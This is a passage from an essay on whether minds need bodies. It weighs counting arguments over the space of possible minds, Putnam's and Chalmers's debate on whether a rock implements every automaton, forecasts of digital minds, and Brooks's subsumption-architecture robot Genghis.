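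Yudkowsky makes the dot so small because humans share one brain architecture, and members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much from one another. Even animals, plants and bacteria share essentially the same ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a rotating wheel. Two AI designs need not have any such machinery in common, so they might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

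Yudkowsky wanted to stop people asking what "AIs" will do, as if they were all alike. He argued that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short page on a website that explained ideas about AI, repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices. It adds that one can still ask what most minds are like. Arbital files the page under the orthogonality thesis, which concerns whether clever AI systems would all end up with similar goals.

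Neither text mentions bodies, but the argument can be applied to them. Yudkowsky distrusts sweeping claims of the kind "every mind has a body" and thinks claims of the kind "at least one mind has no body" are likely to be true. But he says only that there are possible minds with almost any *logically consistent* property. A defender of the constitutive claim thinks that a bodiless mind is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and a contradiction can't exist however many designs are possible. Yudkowsky foresees the reply that anything different is "by definition" not a mind, and he mocks it. He is right to do so when people use it to dismiss an awkward example, but some defenders of embodiment have arguments for their definition, and he doesn't discuss those.

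The dot is also weaker evidence about bodies than it seems. It is small because humans share so many traits at once. One of those traits, such as having a body, could be common outside the dot even if most of the others were rare.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He begins by equating minds with software. If materialism is true, he argues, human and animal minds can be accurately simulated, and those simulations are programs. Every program is a string of binary digits, which represents a whole number, so each possible mind corresponds to a number, although many numbers correspond to no mind.

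Yampolskiy then proves that there are infinitely many minds. He imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N+1. If knowing one different fact is enough to make a different mind, he can repeat this for ever. About 7 billion human minds were alive when he wrote, and about 100 billion had ever existed. They are a finite set within an infinite one, and he points out that the same is true of dog minds, bug minds and all animal minds.

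This conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it is not very informative, because any finite collection is a negligible part of an infinite set in this sense, including all the AI systems anyone will ever build. It also doesn't apply to embodied minds in general, because there are infinitely many possible embodied minds. If the mind with the favourite number has a body, Yampolskiy's proof produces infinitely many minds with bodies. He also suggests a version of the proof that produces new embodiments directly, by giving a mind design more and more sensors or manipulators to control.

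Yampolskiy also describes a way to list all minds. A computer could go through the whole numbers in order, test whether each encodes a mind, and keep those that do. The test is a problem because, by Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. He proposes an arbitrary time limit on the test, which would ensure that the computer always reaches a verdict but might make it reject minds that take a long time to show any intelligence.

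Yampolskiy equates minds with programs, but he writes that a string of digits is not a mind until something embodies it. He thinks one can easily meet this requirement by assuming a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An avatar in a virtual environment would also meet it. On his terms, every mind that runs is embodied. But a program gets a body from an avatar that senses and acts in a simulated world, not from merely running on a machine. Because Yampolskiy accepts both as embodiment, his space contains minds with and without bodies, and he doesn't estimate the proportion of each.

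### Minds that would find a body a burden

Belief in bodiless minds is far older than computers. Thomas Aquinas, for example, wrote a treatise on angels in the thirteenth century. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that computers already contained something like these bodiless minds. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he reaches this idea by first asking whether a human could become a mind without a body.

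He imagines a person in a harness that controls everything the person senses and measures everything the person does. The wearer seems to inhabit a distant robot if engineers connect the harness to one, or a simulated body if they connect it to a computer. Later they connect the nerves directly to the electronics and discard the person's ageing body. As the brain begins to fail, they replace it bit by bit with electronic parts, until the person is a pattern that runs on a machine and could move to other hardware.

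Moravec argues that even this person would still have a body of some kind, either a virtual one or the use of a remote robot. He concludes that a human mind always needs at least the illusion of a body, because people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank. This evidence is rather weak, since people who hallucinate in the tank are still intelligent. Still, Moravec's position on human minds is closer to that of embodiment theorists than one might expect.

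Moravec's example of a truly bodiless mind is an ordinary chess program. It has no knowledge of wooden pieces or an opponent's staring eyes, and it doesn't simulate them. It works on a compact mathematical representation of positions and moves, and any board shown on the screen is for people to look at. Moravec describes the program's consciousness as "pure chess". Like Deep Blue, the program clearly lacks a body, but it is much less clear that it is a mind. Moravec credits it with thoughts and sensations without arguing for them, so the example won't persuade anyone who thinks a chess program has neither.

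He then asks readers to imagine programs for mathematics, engineering, art and business that are at least as clever as people. These programs share a vast computer network with humans who have moved into it, and everyone has to earn the memory and computing time they use, so a simulated body is expensive. Moravec estimated that less than 10^15 bits could encode the equivalent of a human brain, but that simulating the body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times more, or about 10^18 bits in all. An equally intelligent AI system could probably manage with less, because it doesn't need a simulated body as "life support" to stay sane. If it needed no simulated surroundings at all, the memory that held one human could hold about a thousand such systems. Turing had guessed in 1950 that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions, and Moravec adds the memory needed to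 simulate the surroundings a person sees.

The humans in the network would also be slow, because software would have to present everything to them as something physical before they could deal with it. Other programs might appear as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounting entries as gold. Moravec compares such a human to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Competition would tempt people to streamline themselves. They might first replace the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret sense data with simpler programs that supply only the details a person notices. Then they might buy replacements for their innermost mental processes. They would eventually become bodiless minds that were no longer human in any sense.

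Moravec predicts that disembodied "superminds" will fill the network. This is at least a claim about how common bodiless minds will be, but it covers only one imagined economy and depends on the kind of work minds do there. When the work is handling data, a body increases the resources intelligence needs, which is the opposite of the practical claim. But some of Moravec's entities do the equivalent of manual work, converting untouched parts of the universe into more network, and they would presumably need some physical means of doing it. His comparison of a diver with dolphins also suggests a different moral from the one he draws, since dolphins have bodies too and outswim the diver because theirs suit the water.

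Language-model chatbots later became a more convincing example of a bodiless mind than chess programs, because they could discuss almost anything. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) calls them disembodied because they don't interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatial world through a body located in it, and don't share such a world with other embodied agents. They do still run on physical computers. Shanahan limits his discussion to systems like those of early 2024, without images, tools or memory between conversations. He asks what it could mean to call such a system conscious. He doesn't claim that any of them is, and he doubts that there is an ultimately right answer to whether they are.

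A language model has an odd relation to time. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate computation for each. An operator could stop the process between two tokens for a year without changing what came next. A cook's brain can't pause while a pan is boiling, because the pan will boil over. Shanahan adds that an animal's experience at one moment usually resembles its experience just before, since the world it moves through is continuous, whereas one token need not resemble the last. He adapts an image from the psychologist William James, who denied that human consciousness was like a string of separate beads. Shanahan suggests that if it were, the beads would be pearls with slight variations, while a language model's would be a random assortment of colours. He does not conclude that such a system would be aware only of a single instant, because each computation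 takes account of the conversation so far.

It is also unclear what the word "I" refers to when a language model produces it. It could be the trained model, the process running on the hardware, all the copies serving users at that moment, or a single conversation. In the 2013 film *Her*, a man learns that the AI he loves is holding 8,316 other conversations. She knows about them, but the copies Shanahan describes have no access to one another. Users and operators can also copy a conversation, edit it, merge it with another and restart it from the middle, which nobody can do to a person. Shanahan thinks we don't have to choose one meaning of "I", because different contexts can favour different meanings.

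These oddities make minds hard to count in practice. We normally count one mind for each living human body. Without bodies to count, a popular language model could be one mind or many millions. If one different fact makes a different mind, as Yampolskiy assumes, then every conversation is a separate mind, and perhaps every stage of a conversation is too.

Shanahan also draws a map of the space of possible minds, with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He calls the region for highly conscious beings that are hardly human-like the "void of inscrutability". He leaves it empty because he thinks our concept of consciousness doesn't apply to a thing whose behaviour we can't make sense of, however complex it is. Disembodied language models sit at the edge of this void. They are more exotic than a bee or an octopus, which share our embodiment and biological heritage,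 but their use of language is very human-like. Shanahan says the diagram's purpose is purely rhetorical, so its areas don't measure anything. But his reasoning raises a problem for anyone who claims that the space contains infinitely many utterly alien conscious minds.

### Worlds that nobody will visit

Another essay by Moravec, *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), proposes the largest population of minds in this literature. It starts with a simulated person living in a simulated world. The relationships inside the simulation would be the same on any computer that ran the program correctly, regardless of its speed or whether it stored numbers in binary or Roman numerals. To see what is happening inside, an outsider needs an interpretation, which Moravec defines as a mathematical mapping from the states of the process to views meaningful to an observer.

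A small program can usually do the interpreting, but in principle a gigantic lookup table could do it too, by listing a view for every state. One can imagine such a table for any process, even the ticking of a clock, and fill it with scenes from any world. So with the right table, anything simulates any possible world. Moravec accepts every such interpretation, though most people would take this result as a sign that something is wrong with the definition of an interpretation. He appeals to Plato's view that mathematical objects are as real as physical ones, and concludes that each interpretation is "a reality in its own right". On this view, the jostling of atoms in a rock contains self-aware minds, to whom we are meaningless noise.

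The obvious objection is that the table supplies all the information. Moravec partly concedes this with his example of a library that contains every possible book in alphabetical order. To find a particular book, a reader has to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on, which takes as much effort as writing it. The library as a whole therefore contains no information, and Moravec says the same of the set of all interpretations. He still thinks the characters in some of the books can appreciate their own existence.

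In this essay, Moravec writes that we are unlikely to experience more than an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible worlds, and that we may never encounter more than an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible interpretations. He doesn't apply the phrase to minds with bodies. The inhabitants of those other worlds might well have bodies there, as the simulated person at the start of the essay does. He comes closest to the subject when he speculates about death. He thinks a person's consciousness would continue in some other possible world, but says he cannot guess whether it would have a new body or none.

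Moravec also argues that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that can produce our minds. He compares this to the way we come across the number 5 more often in daily life than the number 53,783,425,456, because fewer digits have to match. Like Legg and Hutter, he gives simpler things more weight, so a small set of worlds could have most of the total weight.

His remarks on channels between worlds relate more directly to bodies. Watching a simulation requires only a program that displays it, but interacting with it requires a two-way "conduit" that also carries information in. Even a book can have one, as in the old teaching texts Moravec mentions, which sent readers to page 56 if they had answered A and to page 79 if they had answered B.

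*Existence as Ascription* (Moravec, 1999) considers what happens when an AI in a virtual world loses its link to the people outside. The essay assumes that a properly designed program can be conscious and that life in a virtual world can be as vivid as life in this one. Combining these assumptions gives four cases: a human in the physical world, an AI controlling a physical robot, a human immersed in a virtual world, and an AI linked to a virtual world inside the same computer. In the last case, an experimenter builds a "translating box" to talk with the AI. He is killed on the way home, and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects what is in it. Years later, someone might find the experimenter's notes and build another box, and the AI would then tell a long story about its life since the first box was destroyed.

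Moravec concludes that the AI existed all along, because it was observing itself. This is plausible if one grants his assumption about conscious programs, and it suggests that a mind doesn't need a channel to *our* world. But the AI in the story has a virtual world to live in, and each of the four cases pairs a mind with a world it can experience, so the argument doesn't show that a mind can do without a body. A mind with no channel to any world would be more like the pure thinkers Chalmers discusses.

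Yampolskiy includes far fewer minds than Moravec, who holds that even rocks contain countless minds. Yampolskiy considers only minds that can actively interact with their environment and with other minds, and leaves aside any that might exist in a rock. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about computers and brains but disagree about which minds are typical, because they included different minds in the space.

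### The counting argument in two forms

The weak form of the counting argument concerns human bodies only.

1. The space of possible minds contains every mind that could exist, whether or not it ever does.
2. Under some reasonable measure, minds with human bodies are a vanishingly small part of that space.
3. If only a vanishingly small part of the space has a feature, that feature is not a requirement of mind as such.
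4. Therefore, a human body is not a requirement of mind as such.

Shanahan's version of the space supplies the opening premise. Yudkowsky's dot and Yampolskiy's finite subset both support the premise that human minds are rare, although Yudkowsky was thinking of brains and neither offers a measure. The conclusion is hard to deny, but few people deny it. Defenders of embodiment usually call an octopus intelligent, even though its body is very unlike ours. Even the Dreyfus brothers held that only human-like intelligence requires a body like ours.

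The strong form extends the argument to every kind of body.

1. The space of possible minds contains every mind that could exist, whether or not it ever does.
2. A mind needs at most an interface, and a body is only one of many kinds of interface.
3. Under some reasonable measure, minds with any body at all, physical or virtual, are a vanishingly small part of the space.
4. If only a vanishingly small part of the space has a feature, that feature is not a requirement of mind as such.
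5. Therefore, a body is not a requirement of mind as such.

If this argument is sound, the constitutive claim is false. None of these writers makes the argument in its strong form, which is reconstructed from several of their ideas. The premise about interfaces combines Shanahan's remark that an agent may lack a body with Moravec's bodiless chess program. The premise about rarity is adapted from Yudkowsky's dot, which represented human brains but here represents everything with a body. Moravec's 1998 essay is closest to the whole argument, since it describes an infinity of minds, an infinitesimal fraction and a channel between worlds, but he never says that most minds lack bodies.

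The premise that embodied minds are rare needs separate support, because it doesn't follow from the variety of possible interfaces. One kind among many can still be common, just as the letter *e* is one of twenty-six in the alphabet but makes up about an eighth of the letters in ordinary English text.

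## Whether the counting argument works

To support the premise that embodied minds are rare, someone would have to decide which minds belong in the space of possible minds and then choose a measure over that space. Both are hard, and the strong form of the counting argument would be flawed even if someone did them.

### Which minds to count

Someone who holds the constitutive claim thinks that bodiless minds are impossible, so for them the embodied fraction of possible minds is 1 under any measure. An opponent thinks that the space of possible minds includes bodiless ones too. Counting can't settle their disagreement, because they would first have to agree on which minds are possible to know what to count.

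The strong form of the argument has so many premises that this is hard to see. One of them is that a mind needs at most an interface, and that a body is only one kind of interface. This already implies that a mind doesn't need a body, so the premise about rarity is unnecessary. The fraction of possible minds that have bodies is also irrelevant. Even if it were 99.9%, the other 0.1% would show that a mind can exist without a body.

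Even a successful counting argument would not refute the other two claims about bodies. The developmental claim allows any number of bodiless minds, as long as each once had a body. The practical claim is about how hard intelligence is to achieve, and embodied designs could be easier to find and cheaper to build even if there were a trillion bodiless designs for every embodied one.

One can still grant, for the sake of argument, that both kinds of mind are possible, and ask which is more common.

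### Infinite lists

If Yampolskiy is right, there are infinitely many minds to compare, and they could be listed as mind 1, mind 2, mind 3 and so on. They cannot all be given the same probability, though that would be the obvious measure. If each mind had a probability of one in a million, a million and one of them would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. Any other positive probability would also give a total above 1 once enough minds were included. If each mind had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, and it has to be 1. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by dropping the rule that infinitely many zeros add up to zero, but then treating all the minds alike does not determine the probability of an infinite group of them, such as those with bodies.

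Another approach is to go down the list and see whether the share of embodied minds settles at some figure. This works for whole numbers in their usual order, where the share of even numbers settles at a half. But if the list keeps alternating between the next 99 odd numbers and the next even number, every whole number still appears exactly once, and the share of even numbers settles at 1%. Similarly, if there are infinitely many minds of each kind, a suitable order can make the embodied share settle anywhere from 0% to 100%.

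Yampolskiy lists minds in order of the size of the binary number that encodes them. But that number depends on the programming language, so a different language would put the same minds in a different order. In one of his methods for generating new minds, he adds a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on, and counts each result as a new design. Someone could therefore get more embodied minds near the top of the list by adding slowed copies of one robot.

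Yampolskiy leaves the probability distribution of minds to a future science he calls "intellectology". He also expects this science to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds". But "most" has no definite meaning in that phrase until someone supplies the distribution.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a similar problem about minds that actually exist. He assumes that having a mind means moving between computational states in response to an environment. Turing showed that a very simple device could carry out any computation by reading, writing and erasing characters on a tape. Schwitzgebel imagines an extremely long-lived rabbit doing this by following simple rules, while the environment alters the characters on some stretches of the tape. On his assumption, the whole arrangement could implement a mind exactly like yours.

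If the universe is infinite and varied enough, it contains infinitely many of these rabbits. Starting from any point in space, one could pair the nearest ordinary mind with the nearest rabbit-run mind, then the second nearest of each, and so on, without running out of either. The two groups are therefore the same size in the sense that mathematicians use for infinite sets. Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody is justified in assuming that most minds in the universe are ordinary, or that their own mind probably is.

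The same pairing would work for minds with and without bodies, so this sense of size doesn't help the counting argument. But it may be the wrong sense to use. Doubling pairs every whole number with an even number, yet most people would still say that only half of whole numbers are even. Schwitzgebel considers a reply of this kind, which looks at the ratio within larger and larger samples. If ordinary minds outnumbered rabbit-run minds by a trillion to one within a billion light years, and again within two billion, it would be reasonable to bet on being ordinary. However, it is difficult to choose the sequence of samples without assuming the answer. Distance is a fairly natural choice for minds that exist somewhere, but a mind that never exists isn't at any distance from anything, so the space of possible minds has no equally natural sequence.

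### Programs of a fixed length

One can avoid infinity by considering only programs of a certain length, much as Yudkowsky did with his limit of a trillion bits. There are finitely many such programs, so they can all be given equal weight. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a body, so the figures that follow are only an illustration.

Suppose a particular body, with all its sensors and limbs, takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a program has this body only if those bits appear at a fixed place in it. Half of all programs have the right first bit, a quarter have the right first two, and so on. The share with all 1,000 bits right is 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), which surely counts as vanishingly small.

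But the calculation measures how detailed a requirement is, so it would give the same result if the bits described something other than a body. A text window also needs a description, which has to cover the code for each letter, the signal that ends a message and the place where the reply should go. If that description also takes 1,000 bits, minds with this particular text window are exactly as rare as minds with the body. The same is true of minds that know a certain set of facts, or that meet any other requirement that takes 1,000 bits to state.

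The share also grows with the number of bodies allowed. If about a million different descriptions count as bodies, the share rises to 10^(−295), which is still negligible. But if one in every ten strings of 1,000 bits describes a workable body, a tenth of the programs have one. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer depends on how broadly one defines a body. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose classification Yampolskiy reproduces, distinguishes minds that control one physical or simulated system, several unconnected ones, or a changing number of them. His other two categories are minds made of patterns that arise between a physical system and its surroundings, and minds that make no use of a body in the traditional way. Four of these five categories involve bodies of some kind, but the number of categories doesn't show what share of possible minds have bodies.

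Another problem is that hardly any programs are minds, since most strings of bits do nothing of interest when a computer runs them. The share of programs that have bodies equals the share of minds that have bodies only if having a body doesn't affect a program's chance of being a mind. Defenders of embodiment think it greatly affects that chance, so they have no reason to accept the calculation.

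### Counting machines by their inputs

A different finite count, this time of finite automata, gives the opposite result. *A Census of Finite Automata* (Harrison, 1965) describes these automata as a possible abstraction of a digital computer. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads one symbol at a time. Its whole behaviour fits in a table with one cell for each combination of state and input. Each cell gives the symbol to print and the next state, which can be the same as the current one.

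To count the machines, one counts the ways to fill in the table. With two states and two input symbols there are four cells. If there are also two output symbols, each cell has four possible entries, because either state can go with either output. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 tables. With n states, a input symbols and b output symbols, the number of tables is

(nb)^(na).

The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of input symbols. With ten states and two output symbols, there are 20^10 machines (about 10^13) that have one input symbol and 20^20 (about 10^26) that have two. A machine picked at random from all of these would have about one chance in ten trillion of having a single input symbol.

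Some of these tables describe the same machine with its states renamed. Harrison worked out how many different machines remain after such duplicates are merged. With three states, two input symbols and two output symbols, for example, there are 46,656 tables but only 7,860 different machines. Among ten-state machines, those with two input symbols still far outnumber those with one after merging. Ten states can be renamed in about 3.6 million ways, so merging can't divide the number of two-symbol machines by more than that. Even if it divided their number by that much and left the number of one-symbol machines unchanged, the two-symbol machines would still be nearly three million times as numerous.

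A simple count can favour either side. A defender of embodiment might argue that a body is a richer interface than a text window, so nearly all possible minds have bodies. This argument is no better than the one it reverses. First, a body need not be the richer interface. A toy car with two bumper switches can receive only four different inputs at any moment, while a language model may receive any of many thousands of tokens. Second, almost all the tables are filled with arbitrary entries, and few people would call such machines minds.

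### Whether a rock implements every program

A machine with only one input symbol gets the same input at every step, so it is effectively a machine without inputs. Such machines make it hard to count the minds that physical things actually have. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton that lacks inputs and outputs. If running the right program is enough to have a mind, and one of these automata can be the right program, then a rock has a mind. *Computation Implementation Cognition* draws an even odder conclusion.

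If Putnam is right, each human brain implements infinitely many automata, so each person should have all possible minds at once.

Putnam's proof can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it a little. We can label its states during the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we count the rock as being in state A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6, it goes through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as an automaton that alternates between A and B does. With other labels, it could go through the states of any other automaton without inputs.

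Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that an implementation has to match what the automaton would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. Had the weather changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that has no label. The automaton's table may also contain states that it never reaches on this run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam had matched the rock to the record of a single run, which Chalmers calls a trace. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with the more modest claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. But a trace seems insufficient for a mind. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

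Chalmers then strengthened Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at any setting it is given. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's spare settings can stand for states that the actual run never reaches. Any object with both parts implements every automaton without inputs, and many ordinary objects have both. Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that such automata are far too simple to specify a mind, since each state can lead to only one next state. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, criticizes the rock example in a similar way. By Putnam's logic, a list of consecutive whole numbers implements any computation, because one can match step 1 with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, even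 though this matching only lists the steps.

Inputs make a difference because they let the path branch. The machine's next step depends on both its present state and its input, and a clock that ignores its surroundings can't reproduce that. Putnam had accepted that his result would not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, but he claimed that any system with the same relation between inputs and outputs as an automaton implements it, whatever goes on inside the system. Chalmers found that this is nearly true, except that the system also needs a dial and a memory that records every input it has received. With these additions, a device that prints 0 whatever anyone types implements a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 in either case.

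Chalmers thought this result absurd, and blamed it on treating each internal state as a single item without structure. He proposed a "combinatorial state automaton", whose state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another in the way the program requires. A fake implementation can meet this condition only if every component stores the complete previous state of all the others. With three components, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps, which is impossible for a rock. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation.

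Requiring the parts to interact in the right way rules out the rock without any appeal to inputs and outputs. Chalmers applies this to someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. This person arguably still has inputs, because the visual cortex would respond if stimulated. Even if we ignore inputs, the person has billions of neurons that depend on one another. Either way, the organisation of the brain distinguishes the person from the rock. This favours the premise that a mind needs at most an interface, and suggests that it may not need even that. But Chalmers assumes that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind, which he calls plausible rather than obvious. A defender of the constitutive claim would say that the organisation has to include the rest of the body.

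Chalmers's account lets us count existing minds without concluding that every pebble contains all of them, but the number of minds would not match the number of objects. If one computer ran two sufficiently advanced AI programs at once, he would expect two minds.

### Weighting minds by simplicity or by origin

One could give simpler minds more weight instead of counting all minds equally. Legg and Hutter do this for environments, halving the weight for every extra bit of description. Applying the same rule to minds would solve the problem of infinity, since the weights can shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If a body adds 1,000 bits to a program and changes nothing else, it reduces the program's weight by a factor of about 10^301. But a well-shaped body might do some of the work that the program would otherwise have to do, which would shorten the program. If this removed more bits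 than the body added, the embodied mind would have the greater weight. Finding out how often this happens would require studying robots and animals, since it can't be derived from the weighting rule.

The rule also depends on the choice of reference machine. A program could call up a simulated body with one short instruction on a machine that has the body built in, but describing it on another machine might take millions of bits. The rule also gives the most weight to things that hardly seem to be minds. Yampolskiy mentions a universal Turing machine that needs only 22 instructions and considers counting such machines as minds, which would give one of them more weight than everyone who has ever lived.

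It seems more sensible to weight minds by how likely they are to come into existence. *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (MinibearRex, 2012), a forum thread for people rereading Yudkowsky's essay, contains a good argument for doing so. One contributor suggested that simulated minds that suffer must be a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Another replied that this fraction has almost nothing to do with the chance of someone creating such a mind, because people choose a design, or aim at one and narrowly miss, rather than picking minds at random.

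Evolution doesn't pick at random either. *Counting Arguments and AI*, an online essay, points out that evolution reuses and modifies existing parts. Hands and feet have basically the same bones in slightly different arrangements, and the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. A count that treats every part as an independent choice therefore makes the actual results look far less likely than they were. Weighting minds by what evolution has produced on Earth gives an embodied share of 100%.

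Engineers may produce a different mixture. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many digital minds there will be up to 2050. He counts systems with several of five traits that make a system seem to have a mind: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate a physical or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and flexible intelligence. He doesn't try to decide which systems will be conscious. He goes through possible products, such as virtual friends, robot nannies and military drones, and estimates how many of each people will use.

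His median estimates add up to about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The uncertainty is huge, and his high estimate for 2050 is 91 billion. He expects robots to be a relatively small portion of the total. A company can copy software cheaply and deploy it quickly, whereas every robot needs hardware, and progress in robotics is hard to predict.

This is better evidence about how common bodiless minds will be than any count of programs, because it takes into account how minds get made. But it gives little support to the strong form of the counting argument, since a relatively small portion is much more than a vanishingly small one, and the forecast covers only a few decades on one planet. It also has little bearing on the practical claim. Copying an intelligent program may be cheaper than making another robot, even if a body would have made the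 intelligence easier to develop.

Systems other than robots can also have bodies. Shiller's categories include characters in computer games and "simulants", which would live out their lives in simulated worlds. Many of these would sense and act through virtual bodies. In his median estimates, game characters and other partners in make-believe are among the most numerous digital minds, and he thinks simulants could be the largest group. So bodies could be common among digital minds even if physical bodies were rare.

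Shiller's ranking changes a good deal when he weights his figures. By number, virtual assistants, virtual friends and partners in make-believe rank highest at the median. When he multiplies the numbers by hours of use and by a score for the five traits, virtual friends and robot pets rank highest. He assumes that a robot pet is active for three hours a day and a virtual friend for six hours a week, so each pet runs for three and a half times as long. The score also favours robots. A robot pet gets 0.87 and a virtual pet 0.54, mostly because the robot has to find its way around a real home. Someone who thinks this ability has little to do with having a mind would choose a different score and get a different ranking.

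### A small and biased sample

The strong form of the counting argument does not refute the constitutive claim. It gives us only a reason to be cautious about generalising from human minds, or from animal minds in general.

Until recently, every mind we could study came from evolution on a single planet. Natural selection works on things that survive and reproduce, so any intelligence it produced was going to have a body, whether or not intelligence requires one. For the same reason, every intelligent animal has ancestors and needs food, but few people would say thinking requires either. The fact that all intelligent animals have bodies is therefore weak evidence that intelligence depends on having one. Language models are also a narrow sample, because engineers built them all by similar methods and trained them largely on human writing. Their failures are equally weak evidence about what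 every bodiless mind must lack.

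## 1986 to 2009: robots built to be intelligent through their bodies

Robots let engineers, who can choose a machine's body as well as its program, widen the sample. For decades, reasoning was the easy part of building one, which surprised many people in AI.

### Why blocks were harder than theorems

By the 1960s, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. At the end of the decade, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that programs could begin to handle real objects. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, describes the result as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but even the best robot-control programs took hours to find and lift a few blocks on a table, often failed, and did much worse than a six-month-old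 child. When Moravec wrote, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but there was still no robot that could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

Moravec's explanation is that sight and movement have helped animals outlive their rivals for hundreds of millions of years, so our ancestors became extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thinks the brain does it very poorly. People hadn't realised this because they had nothing to compare themselves with. To show how much work seeing takes, he compared the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer vision programs that do similar jobs. He estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations per second, about the power of an average supercomputer at the time, and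 that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand supercomputers.

A skill's evolutionary age explains why people find seeing easier than calculus, but it is a less reliable guide to what engineers will find hard. Language, like chess, is recent by evolutionary standards, yet programs beat chess grandmasters long before any could hold a decent conversation. How much computation and background knowledge a task requires seems to matter more than how old the skill is.

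Moravec concluded that the fastest route to intelligent machines was to follow the order of evolution, giving robots a few abilities at a time. He predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile by 2010 and robots that could reason like people by 2040. He expected the reasoning itself to come from the conventional AI industry. The robot would supply a simulation of its surroundings, which a reasoning program could use to check, for instance, whether there was a knife on the countertop. Moravec was therefore making the practical claim that bodies are a good way to develop intelligence. His evidence even counts a little against the constitutive claim, since the programs that matched college freshmen had no bodies.

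### Genghis, layer by layer

Most robots of the period used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned from the model, and then moved. Brooks thought the model was the mistake, and in 1986 he published an alternative called the subsumption architecture. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes how he divided a robot into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through sensing and action, instead of into stages that pass descriptions to one another. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) argues that the design of ordinary computers had shaped how AI researchers understood thought.

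The clearest example is Genghis, a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long that weighed about a kilogram. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, explains how he built its control system. Each stiff leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to lift it. The robot also had two whiskers, tilt sensors, six infrared sensors that responded to warm moving things, and a crude way to measure the force on each motor. It had about one kilobyte of working memory.

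The control system was a network of 57 finite automata, each with a few added registers and timers. They sent one another messages of at most eight bits. To add a new ability, Brooks connected new automata to the existing wires, where they could block a message or replace it with one of their own. Each block or replacement lasted only 0.08 seconds, so a new automaton had to keep sending messages to stay in control. Brooks left the older layers unchanged, and they took over again whenever the new automaton stopped sending messages.

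Brooks started with standing. Two automata per leg held the motors at fixed positions, so the robot stood up when someone switched it on.

Walking took another 20 automata. Each leg had three: one put the leg down whenever it was up, one lifted it when triggered, and one swung it forward whenever it was raised. A single automaton for the whole robot added up the forward and backward angles of all six legs and adjusted them to bring the total back to zero. So when one leg swung forward, the others moved back a little, and because they were on the ground, this pushed the body forward. The last automaton triggered the legs in sequence. Triggering them three at a time produced the alternating tripod gait well known from insects, and triggering them one by one produced a ripple from back to front.

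The robot could now walk, but it pitched and rolled badly on rough ground. In the next layer, Brooks made each leg give way when the force on it rose too high, which reduced the variation in pitch by about a third on a test course with a single five-centimetre obstacle. Further automata raised a leg higher on its next step if something had obstructed its swing, and raised the front legs higher if a whisker touched an obstacle. When the robot tipped, however, the most heavily loaded legs gave way and it tipped further. Two more automata switched this reflex off at steep angles, and the variation in pitch fell to just over half its original value.

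The last two layers made Genghis appear to have a purpose. One stopped it from walking unless its infrared sensors had just detected movement. The other, a single automaton, shortened the backward swing of the legs on the side of the movement, which turned the robot that way. Genghis then followed a person who walked slowly.

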